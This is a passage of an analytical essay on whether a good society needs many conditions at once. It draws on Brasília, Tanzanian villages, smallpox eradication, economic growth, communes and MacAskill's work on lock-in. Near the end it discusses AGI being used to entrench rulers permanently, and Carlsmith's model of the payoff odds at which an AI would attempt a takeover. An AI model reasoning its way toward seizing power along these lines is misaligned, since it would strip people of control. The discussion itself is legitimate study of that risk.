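Brazil opened its new capital in 1960, after only a few years of construction. President Juscelino Kubitschek wanted a city that would show Brazilians their future. Lúcio Costa planned the city and Oscar Niemeyer designed the main buildings. Most residents would live in *superquadras*, groups of similar apartment blocks for 1,500 to 2,500 people, each with its own nursery and primary school.

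The plan for Brasília left out the busy streets and small squares where people in other Brazilian cities met by chance. It put homes, offices and entertainment in separate zones with wide roads between them. The first residents invented a word, *brasilite* ("Brasília-itis"), for what this did to their spirits. When the anthropologist James Holston asked a class of nine-year-olds, most of whom lived in the city's apartment blocks (*superquadras*), to draw a home, they all drew a house with a pitched roof.

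The planners also failed to provide for the people who built the city. They expected more than 60,000 construction workers to leave when the job was done, but many built houses on spare land, then organised to demand services and legal ownership. Politicians who wanted their votes had reason to listen. By 1980, 75% of the population lived in settlements that the planners had not expected, and the planned city held fewer than half of the 557,000 people it was meant for.

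Scott partly credits Brazil's fairly competitive politics for this, so his fourth condition was largely missing. But the army took power in 1964, and in 1971 the authorities moved about 80,000 squatters from near the centre to a new town, Ceilândia. The poor still lived in the capital, but often far from their jobs.

The Federal District, which contains the planned city and the towns around it, had 2.98 million people in 2024, according to IPEDF's *PDAD Ampliada* (2025). The planned city would hold less than a fifth of them even at its intended size. Most people in the District seem to like living there. In ABC Dados' *Pesquisa de Opinião Avaliação do Governo* (2025), an online survey of 1,498 people, 26% were very satisfied with living in the District, 53% were satisfied, and 19% were less than satisfied.

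Those figures cover the whole District, so they don't show how people rate the part Costa planned. An older survey, Codeplan's *Pesquisa de Opinião*, found that about 90% of people in three wealthy suburbs were satisfied with where they lived, compared with 74% everywhere else. But the 74% figure combines the planned centre with much poorer towns.

*Habitação em Superquadra* (Zapatel, 1993), a study of ten of the earliest apartment blocks, provides the most direct evidence on the planned housing. Residents rated the blocks well overall. Shops and schools were close by, so children could get around without their parents, who had more time for other things. Zapatel also found that separating the city's functions had limited people's social life, as Scott says. However, 80% of the flats housed people who had come to the city by 1975, and anyone who hated living there had probably left.

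Residents' main complaints now have little to do with architecture. In *Avaliação de Governo no Distrito Federal*, Renno, Bertholini and colleagues (2025) asked 1,000 residents to name the Federal District's worst problem, and 49% said health care and 17% said crime or public safety. Brasília ranked third among Brazil's capitals in a 2025 index of social progress, according to Por Dentro de Minas.

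Brasília failed as an ideal, since Kubitschek's planners wanted a city without class divisions and got one where the rich and poor live far apart. It has done fairly well as a place to live, partly because government jobs have made the District one of the richest parts of Brazil. Its residents also supplied much of what the plan lacked. This was repair, in the sense used earlier for the kibbutzim, and it was possible because people could build without authorisation.

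### Coercion, ignorance or a narrow target

These failures could mean that few ways of organising a society work and the planners missed them, but Scott thinks the plans failed because every working society depends on practical knowledge that no plan can fully contain. For example, workers who want to put pressure on an employer can nearly stop production by following the official rules exactly, because the rules leave out what people do to make the job possible.

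Tanzanian farming shows that people can often meet a long list of conditions if those who know the conditions make the decisions. A homestead needed water, firewood, fertile soil and fields close enough to guard. Farmers had been meeting these needs for generations, in ways that varied with the rainfall and the soil. The planners missed them because they chose sites by looking for blank spots on a map near a road.

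Some critics think Scott blames the wrong thing. *A review of Seeing Like a State in six tweets* compares his four conditions to a list of the causes of a wildfire that includes dry brush, a long drought, strong winds and an arsonist, who represents the authoritarian state. The critic has a point, even if all four conditions are equally necessary. Nearly every modern government keeps detailed records of its citizens, but very few burn down farmers' houses, so record-keeping does little to explain why some plans became disasters and others didn't.

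The Ruvuma villages also support the critic. They were communal, as Nyerere wanted, and people in neighbouring villages envied them until the party closed them down. Outside money had helped, so we can't be sure they would have lasted. But coercion and ignorance are hard to separate, because force also stops information from reaching the people in charge. Tanzanian officials competed to report the largest numbers of people moved, and Nyerere saw the campaign mostly through their reports. Popper had warned that this would happen to planners who can ignore complaints.

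Scott's choice of cases is a bigger problem. Suppose a researcher studies ten planning disasters and finds all four conditions in each. If only those ten plans ever met the conditions, then the conditions always led to disaster, but if a thousand plans met them, they might have done so only 1% of the time. The researcher can't tell which without looking at the plans that turned out well. Scott wrote a chapter on the Tennessee Valley Authority, an ambitious programme of dams and regional development in the United States, but cut it to save space. It would have been a useful test, because the planners there had much the same faith in large-scale design but worked in a democracy.

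He criticizes planning that leaves no room for local knowledge, but he doesn't claim that all planning fails. He lists public health among the things that official records make possible.

### Smallpox eradication

The campaign against smallpox is a good test of whether a very large plan can work, because its organisers kept unusually full records. The World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified programme in 1967, when the disease was killing around two million people a year. The last person to catch it naturally fell ill in Somalia in October 1977, and in 1980 the WHO declared that smallpox no longer existed outside laboratories. The programme cost roughly $300 million, including both international and national spending.

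The campaign had a central plan and a single goal for the whole world, but its methods changed. It originally aimed to vaccinate at least 80% of people in every affected country. In Nigeria, a team short of vaccine tried finding each case quickly and vaccinating only the people around it. This worked so well that the rest of the programme adopted it. In a town of 10,000 people with ten cases, each with 50 contacts, the old method would need 8,000 vaccinations and the new one about 500.

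Local staff worked out how to find the cases, for example by showing pictures of the rash in markets and schools and offering rewards for reports. They also sometimes used force. The historian Paul Greenough has described how teams in India and Bangladesh broke into homes and held people down to vaccinate them. The campaign was still an achievement, but it isn't a clean example of planning by consent.

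Eradicating smallpox was itself conjunctive. It was possible because smallpox infects only humans, causes a rash that anyone can recognise, and can be prevented by a vaccine that keeps well in hot countries and protects for years after one dose. The WHO's campaign to eradicate malaria, which ran from 1955 to 1969, met fewer such conditions. The mosquitoes that carry malaria became resistant to the insecticides, and the campaign eliminated the disease in some countries but not worldwide.

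So a plan that requires many things to go right can succeed on a huge scale, including in countries with very different governments. But eradicating smallpox was an easier kind of goal than creating an ideal society, because almost everyone wanted to be rid of the disease and health workers could check whether a village still had any cases. Costa could not have checked in a similar way whether Brasília was a good city.

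### One recipe for prosperity or many

If good societies need one demanding set of institutions, the successful ones should resemble each other. Economists have debated a narrower question, whether countries have to adopt the same institutions to become rich. Economic growth is better recorded than most other kinds of success, but income is only one of the three goods in the Human Development Index, and a country can grow quickly while it treats many of its people badly.

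Dani Rodrik, an economist at Harvard, argues in *One Economics, Many Recipes* (2007) that growing economies meet the same basic needs through different institutions. For example, investors need to trust that nobody will seize their profits, and producers need a reason to produce more. China met both needs in the 1980s without copying Western institutions. Local governments owned many of the new rural firms and shared in their earnings, which gave officials a reason to protect them.

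China gave farmers an incentive to grow more through *dual-track* pricing. Suppose a farmer has to sell the state 100 kilos of grain at 1 yuan a kilo but can sell anything above that at the market price of 2 yuan. Each extra kilo earns 2 yuan, as it would in a free market. The state still gets cheap grain for the cities, so few people have reason to oppose the reform. South Korea and Taiwan grew by subsidising exporters and guiding investment, while Hong Kong left trade almost entirely free.

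In a 2005 paper, Rodrik also studied *growth accelerations* with Ricardo Hausmann and Lant Pritchett. These are periods when a country's growth rate rose by at least two percentage points and stayed up for eight years. They found more than 80 between the 1950s and the 1990s, and a country had about a 25% chance of starting one in any decade. Most accelerations did not follow a major economic reform, and most major reforms did not lead to an acceleration. This is good evidence that a country can start growing without first building a long list of institutions.

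Rodrik, Hausmann and Andrés Velasco explained how this could happen. They suggest that reformers look for the *binding constraint*, the obstacle that most holds an economy back, and deal with it first. In Brazil, they saw high interest rates as a clue that firms had good projects but couldn't get the money for them. In El Salvador, money was available and the government had already made many of the usual reforms, but firms saw few things worth investing in. The same reform could therefore help one of these countries a lot and do little for the other.

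The idea works even when the conditions for growth are strong complements. Suppose an economy's output is proportional to the lowest of its scores on five conditions, and the scores are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. Raising the lowest score to 0.6 doubles output, while raising any of the others does nothing. But if two conditions score 0.3, raising either one alone does nothing, and the reformer is stuck like the country that had to free its press and its courts together. Whether a country can progress one step at a time depends on how many obstacles limit its growth at once. The growth accelerations suggest that many countries were not stuck, at least at first.

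Growth is harder to sustain than to start, and Rodrik himself thinks it takes stronger institutions, because an economy has to survive falling export prices and other shocks. His opponents put more weight on institutions. In *Why Nations Fail* (2012), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that lasting prosperity needs both *inclusive* economic institutions, such as secure property and open competition, and inclusive political ones, in which power is widely shared but the state is strong enough to keep order. They expect that a small group in power will sooner or later block new businesses that threaten its position.

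Douglass North, John Wallis and Barry Weingast argue in *Violence and Social Orders* (2009) that a society can open its economy and politics to everyone only after its elites accept the rule of law among themselves, its organisations can outlive their founders, and its politicians control the army. They estimate that only about 15% of the world's people live in such societies. This low share fits a conjunctive account, but it could also mean that these institutions are fairly new and still spreading.

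The statistical evidence for a long list of conditions is weaker than it may seem. In a famous 2001 study of 64 former colonies, Acemoglu, Robinson and Simon Johnson used the death rates of early European settlers to estimate how institutions affect income today. They found a large effect, but their main measure of institutions was the risk that a government would seize private property. This is a single condition, so the result can't show that a country needs many. The economist David Albouy later pointed out that only 28 of the 64 countries had death rates from within their own borders.

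Nearly all of today's rich countries are peaceful, collect taxes effectively and enforce contracts. Most of those without large oil revenues are democracies, though Singapore became rich under one dominant party. Rich countries also differ in ways that matter to their residents. Denmark collects more than two-fifths of its national income in tax and the United States about a quarter, and the two countries leave very different amounts of health care and education to private spending.

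Much of this dispute depends on how generally we describe the conditions. "Investors are safe from seizure" may be on every list, while "courts protect private owners" is only one way to achieve it. A good outcome can require every function on a list (conjunctive) but allow any of several institutions to serve each one (disjunctive). Suppose a country needs five functions, and any arrangement it tries has an independent 50% chance of working. If only one arrangement is available for each function, the country has about a 3% chance of securing all five. If it can try up to three for each, the chance is about 51%.

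That improvement depends on being able to abandon an arrangement that fails. Tanzania's government repealed its law on ujamaa villages in 1982, seven years after passing it and about twelve years after officials began forcing people in Dodoma to move.

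## How much can small communities tell us about the long-term future?

Nobody has watched a civilisation last a million years, so evidence about the long-term future has to come from smaller and shorter-lived societies. As with unconvincing utopias, a commune's failure supports the conjunctive view only if communes would fail more often when that view is true than when it is false.

### How much one failure should count

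Suppose, using invented figures, that communes fail 90% of the time if the conjunctive view is true and 70% of the time if it is false. Someone with 50% confidence in the view should move to 56% after learning that one commune failed, because 0.9 divided by the sum of 0.9 and 0.7 is about 0.56. Learning of one success should instead move them from 50% to 25%, because success is three times as likely if the view is false, and it would take more than four failures to cancel that success.

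If ten communes fail independently, confidence rises to 93%. If one of the ten survives, confidence rises only to 76%, and if two survive, it falls to 45%. The few communities that last therefore matter as much as the many that close, and the result depends heavily on whether we count the Hutterites as one success or as hundreds.

Failures with a shared cause are much weaker evidence. Abramitzky and Lavy, for instance, describe how living standards fell and members left in large numbers across many kibbutzim at once during the kibbutz debt crisis. Suppose that on either view there is a 50% chance of a slump that closes every commune, and that the overall failure rates are still 90% and 70%. If all ten communes then close, confidence in the conjunctive view should rise only to 53%. That is less than one failure on its own would justify, because ten closures together are mostly evidence of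 a slump.

The bigger problem is that nobody has derived a failure rate for communes from either view. The conjunctive view is about how much of its possible value a civilisation achieves, and it doesn't directly predict whether a commune of twenty people will stay solvent. How much communes can teach us therefore depends mainly on whether they resemble civilisations in the relevant way. Suppose there is only a one in ten chance that they do, and that otherwise 70% of them fail whichever view is true. The conjunctive view then predicts a failure rate of 72%, and seeing one commune fail would raise a person's confidence in that view from 50% to about 51%.

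### Somewhere else to go

A commune can lose members because life outside has improved, even if life inside hasn't got worse. The kibbutzim tended to lose their most skilled members this way, though Abramitzky (2008), in *The Limits of Equality*, found that a kibbutz's common wealth helped to keep people. A civilisation that includes everyone has no richer neighbour to lose people to, so in this respect the closure of communes makes a good society look harder to sustain than it would be.

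But the freedom to leave also protects members, and it may make a community work better. Lin (1990), in *Collectivization and China's Agricultural Crisis in 1959-1961*, argued that it did so on Chinese collective farms. Farm work is hard to supervise, so a collective farm depends on each household's willingness to work hard. As long as households could withdraw, each had a reason not to shirk, because the others might respond by leaving. In the autumn of 1958 the government took away the right to withdraw, and Lin argued that this removed the threat that had kept people working.

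China's grain output fell from 200 million tonnes in 1958 to 170 million in 1959 and 144 million in 1960. Estimates of the famine's death toll range from about 16 million to 30 million. *On the Causes of China's Agricultural Crisis and the Great Leap Famine*, a 1998 review by Lin and Yang, attributes the deaths to the food shortage and to a rationing system that protected city residents at farmers' expense. Lin and Yang think the loss of exit rights best explains why farms produced less from the same land, labour and equipment. Productivity dropped in 1959 and stayed low until 1978. One study estimates that the later return to household farming raised it by 20%, and another estimates 32%.

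This evidence is suggestive but disputed. In 2005 Yang himself, working with Wei Li, found that the diversion of workers from farming caused much of the damage and that the loss of exit rights had no statistically significant effect. About 41 million workers, a fifth of the total, left farming between 1957 and 1958, many of them to make iron and steel. Households that can't leave can also punish shirkers by working less themselves, so compulsion doesn't remove every reason to work. The economist W. Bentley MacLeod argued that a collective must make leaving difficult, since otherwise members could shirk and then quit. The kibbutzim made leaving difficult but never forbade it.

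Nearly all the communes in the historical record let people leave, at least officially. A future society with nowhere outside it to go would be more like the Chinese collectives after 1958, which members could not leave. If Lin is right that the freedom to leave helped voluntary communities work, communes give too hopeful a picture of such a society.

A settlement on Mars would be an intermediate case. In *To Each According to Their Space-Need*, Weinersmith, Weinersmith and colleagues look to communes for lessons about settling space. Most earlier work on space settlement has concerned engineering. The comparison is closer than most because a settlement would be small and its members would depend on each other. But opportunities to fly between Mars and Earth come only about every 26 months, so a settler who fell out with the others could not leave as easily as a commune member could.

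### Help, volunteers and second chances

Communes rely heavily on the society around them. They sell traps or hammocks to outsiders and buy tools they could never make. That society's courts enforce their contracts, and its army keeps out invaders. A whole civilisation has to provide this itself, so a successful commune has met fewer conditions than a successful civilisation would need to. But the outside world also brings trouble, such as the banking crash that hurt Oneida, and some communities might have lasted longer without such trouble.

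Most communes are also small and short of money, which makes them fragile for reasons that have little to do with their ideals. One fire or one bad quarrel can end them. A large society can spread such losses, although it can't insure itself against a disaster that strikes everywhere at once. But small communities can more easily get their members to contribute, because people who eat together can see who isn't doing their share and show their disapproval. That kind of social pressure won't discipline a population of eight billion.

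The members are also unusual. According to Stanford Magazine, most of the early kibbutz settlers were idealists, but people born into a kibbutz had weaker convictions and gave more weight to practical matters. The second and third generations are more relevant to the long-term future than the founders, because every lasting society eventually consists of people who never chose it, but many communes closed before they had a second generation.

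Finally, the members of a commune usually lose little if it fails. They can go home, and someone else can try again next year. People take more risks when they have less to lose, so a high failure rate is partly a result of founders taking risks they could recover from. A civilisation with more to lose might be more careful, but it might also get only one attempt.

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare reaching a near-best future to sailing to an uninhabited island. Success depends on how large and close the island is, how well the crew can navigate, and whether they can send out smaller boats to look for it. Communes are like those smaller boats. When one fails, we can learn something about communes and their local conditions, but very little about how wide the range of near-best futures is.

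### When nobody can undo a mistake

Communities and governments, or their successors, have usually been able to change course. Many people expect this to continue, and conclude that the effects of anything we do to improve the distant future will eventually fade. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) responds that some events this century could affect the future for as long as civilisation lasts.

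MacAskill is looking for effects that meet three tests: history could easily have gone another way, the effects last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and they predictably change how good we should expect the future to be. He borrows a broad definition of lock-in from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which a feature of the future is locked in once its set of possibilities has become much smaller. This doesn't require everything to stop changing, and a dictator who could change his mind but never will counts as a case of lock-in.

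The past has been full of upheaval, but MacAskill points out that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles into one slot. He thinks two of the main causes of upheaval could end. The first is that rulers die, their children want different things, and the institutions they leave behind drift away from their purpose. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) could change this in several ways:

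- A government could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, give it control of the police and army, and keep copies of it in several places. It could then reload the original from time to time to check that later versions had not drifted.
- Rulers could live indefinitely, either as people who no longer age or as digital copies. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the Politburo with copies of himself.
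- People could choose the values of the next generation, most of whom might be digital. A dictator would not need secret police if every citizen had been designed to be loyal.
- People could edit their own minds, for instance to make their religious faith unshakeable.

The other cause of upheaval is disruption that rulers fail to prevent. Several developments could make this less common. New inventions would stop once people had discovered everything they could. One country might become so powerful that it had no rivals. Or defence might become much easier than attack, so that whoever first claimed a star system could keep it permanently.

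A government would not need a perfect method of control at the start. If it was secure for ten years, it could use them to secure the next twenty, and those to secure the next forty. MacAskill calls this process "lock-in escape velocity". It works only if each stage is safer than the last. If every stage has a 10% chance of failure, the government has only a 35% chance of getting through ten of them, which would take about 10,000 years. If the chance of failure starts at 10% and halves at each stage, its chance of lasting forever is 81%.

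MacAskill estimates that the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This figure is his own judgement. He has good historical evidence that rulers often try to make their values permanent. In the thirteenth century, for example, a crusade killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of a dissenting Christian sect in southern France. His evidence on whether such attempts can succeed for millions of years is much weaker, since none began that long ago.

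In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson replies that even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so its rule could not last forever. That seems right, but a billion years of misrule would still be very bad. Hanson also notes that MacAskill would like a central power strong enough to pause cultural change and limit competition between values. But such a power could itself become impossible to remove.

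Communes tell us little about any of this, because their founders died, their children had other ideas, and the society around them kept changing. Lock-in would also change which difficulties matter. A good society that nobody could overturn would not have to struggle to survive, as most communes did, but people would have to get the important things right before lock-in. In the earlier example, being able to repair failed conditions raised the chance of meeting all ten from 35% to about 82%. If lock-in came before the repairs, the chance would stay at 35%.

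### Goals taken to an extreme

The claim that value is fragile is partly about extreme optimisation, in which a very powerful agent pursues a goal as hard as it can. As in the debate about faces, the worry is that a very thorough search will reach unfamiliar cases. Carlsmith notes that two sets of human values can also agree about familiar cases but disagree completely about unfamiliar ones.

Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines that share a track through the centre of a city and then separate. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who follow strict rules all agree that it's good to give to charity and bad to steal from the poor. But following one theory to its limit might mean filling the universe with drugged rats, and following another might mean singing hymns for eternity. Carlsmith points out that, by this reasoning, most people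 might find each other's ideal universes almost worthless. He doesn't fully accept that conclusion, and thinks a great many people would do much better than an AI with an arbitrary goal.

Small errors in scoring possible futures don't always lead to a much worse choice. If an agent's scores are never off by more than 0.05, the future it ranks highest is at most 0.1 worse than the best one, however hard it searches. The danger comes from scores that are nearly right in ordinary cases but badly wrong in unusual ones.

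Carlsmith also separates this issue from the question of whether an AI would try to seize power. Suppose an AI gives a value of 1 to a world it controls, 0 to a failed attempt at control and 0.99 to a world that people run, and has no scruples about its methods. If it is certain to succeed, it will take over for the sake of the last 0.01, so fragility isn't needed to explain the takeover. Otherwise, it will try only if its chance of success is above 99%. But if value is fragile from the AI's side too, and a world run by people is worth only 0.05 to it, it will try whenever its chance is above 5%. Fragility therefore matters to what an AI would do after taking over and to whether it would risk an attempt that might fail, but much less to whether it would try when taking over is easy.

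Communes give almost no evidence about fragility in this sense. Carlsmith notes that no single agent in history has made its values consistent and then rearranged everything within reach to suit them. A commune that pushes one value too far runs out of money or members long before it reaches the strange cases. Even at Jonestown, where people could not leave, the leader had only ordinary technology and about a thousand followers. We should expect about the same number of communes to have closed in Ohio in the 1820s whether value is fragile or robust under extreme optimisation, so those closures should hardly change anyone's mind about which it is.

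States have come somewhat closer. During the Great Leap Forward, China's leaders wanted large harvests and accepted wildly exaggerated reports of them. Mao believed the country had solved its grain problem and proposed using only a third of the sown land for grain, and in 1959 the area under grain fell by nearly 10%, according to Lin and Yang. Reported harvests stopped tracking real ones just when people were trying hardest to raise them. But the leaders were wrong about the facts, so this case doesn't show what would happen if a ruler had accurate information and slightly wrong values. If Katja Grace is right that powerful AI won't push its goals to an extreme, that situation may never arise.

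### Whether small groups have it easier

A defender of the conjunctive view can reply that communes had an easier task than the world as a whole. Their members wanted to be there, shared an ideal and could turn away people who didn't share it. If a hundred willing believers can't sustain a good society, it should be even harder for a divided world of billions, most of whom never agreed to pursue a shared ideal.

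This argument works well against ideals that need everybody's devotion. The kibbutzim chose their members carefully and made leaving expensive, and most of them still gave up equal pay. It would be surprising if a whole country could keep equal pay more easily without force. Abramitzky's finding about common wealth weakens even this argument a little, since a very rich society could give its most productive members more reason to stay.

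The argument is much weaker for societies that don't require people to share an ideal. Danes disagree about religion, politics and how to live, yet Denmark has outlasted nearly every commune, and most people would probably rather live there. It doesn't depend on its citizens' devotion because it has police, courts, taxes and elections, which few communes wanted or were able to maintain.

Larger communities can satisfy some conjunctions of conditions more easily. Suppose a community needs a good farmer, a good bookkeeper and a good mediator, and each adult has an independent 5% chance of being good at each job. A community of 20 adults has about a 64% chance of filling a given job well and a 26% chance of filling all three. With 200 adults, the chance of filling all three is over 99.9%. A large society can also let people with different ideals live apart, which a community sharing one house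 can't do.

Scale makes some problems worse. Nobody can dismiss a whole electorate, and large societies can fight wars that small ones can't. Nate Soares took the world's response to COVID-19 as a sign of how competent humanity is. One pandemic is a small sample, but it tested governments responsible for billions of people who, unlike the members of intentional communities, had not volunteered.

The other advantage is that a civilisation can keep records of a failed attempt and try again, whereas a commune that closes after two years can't use what it learned. Suppose a first attempt at a good society has a 20% chance of success, and people learn enough from each failure to add 5 percentage points to the next attempt's chance. The chance of at least one success in five attempts is then 84%, compared with 67% if nobody learns anything. If something makes the first attempt permanent, the chance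 stays at 20%.
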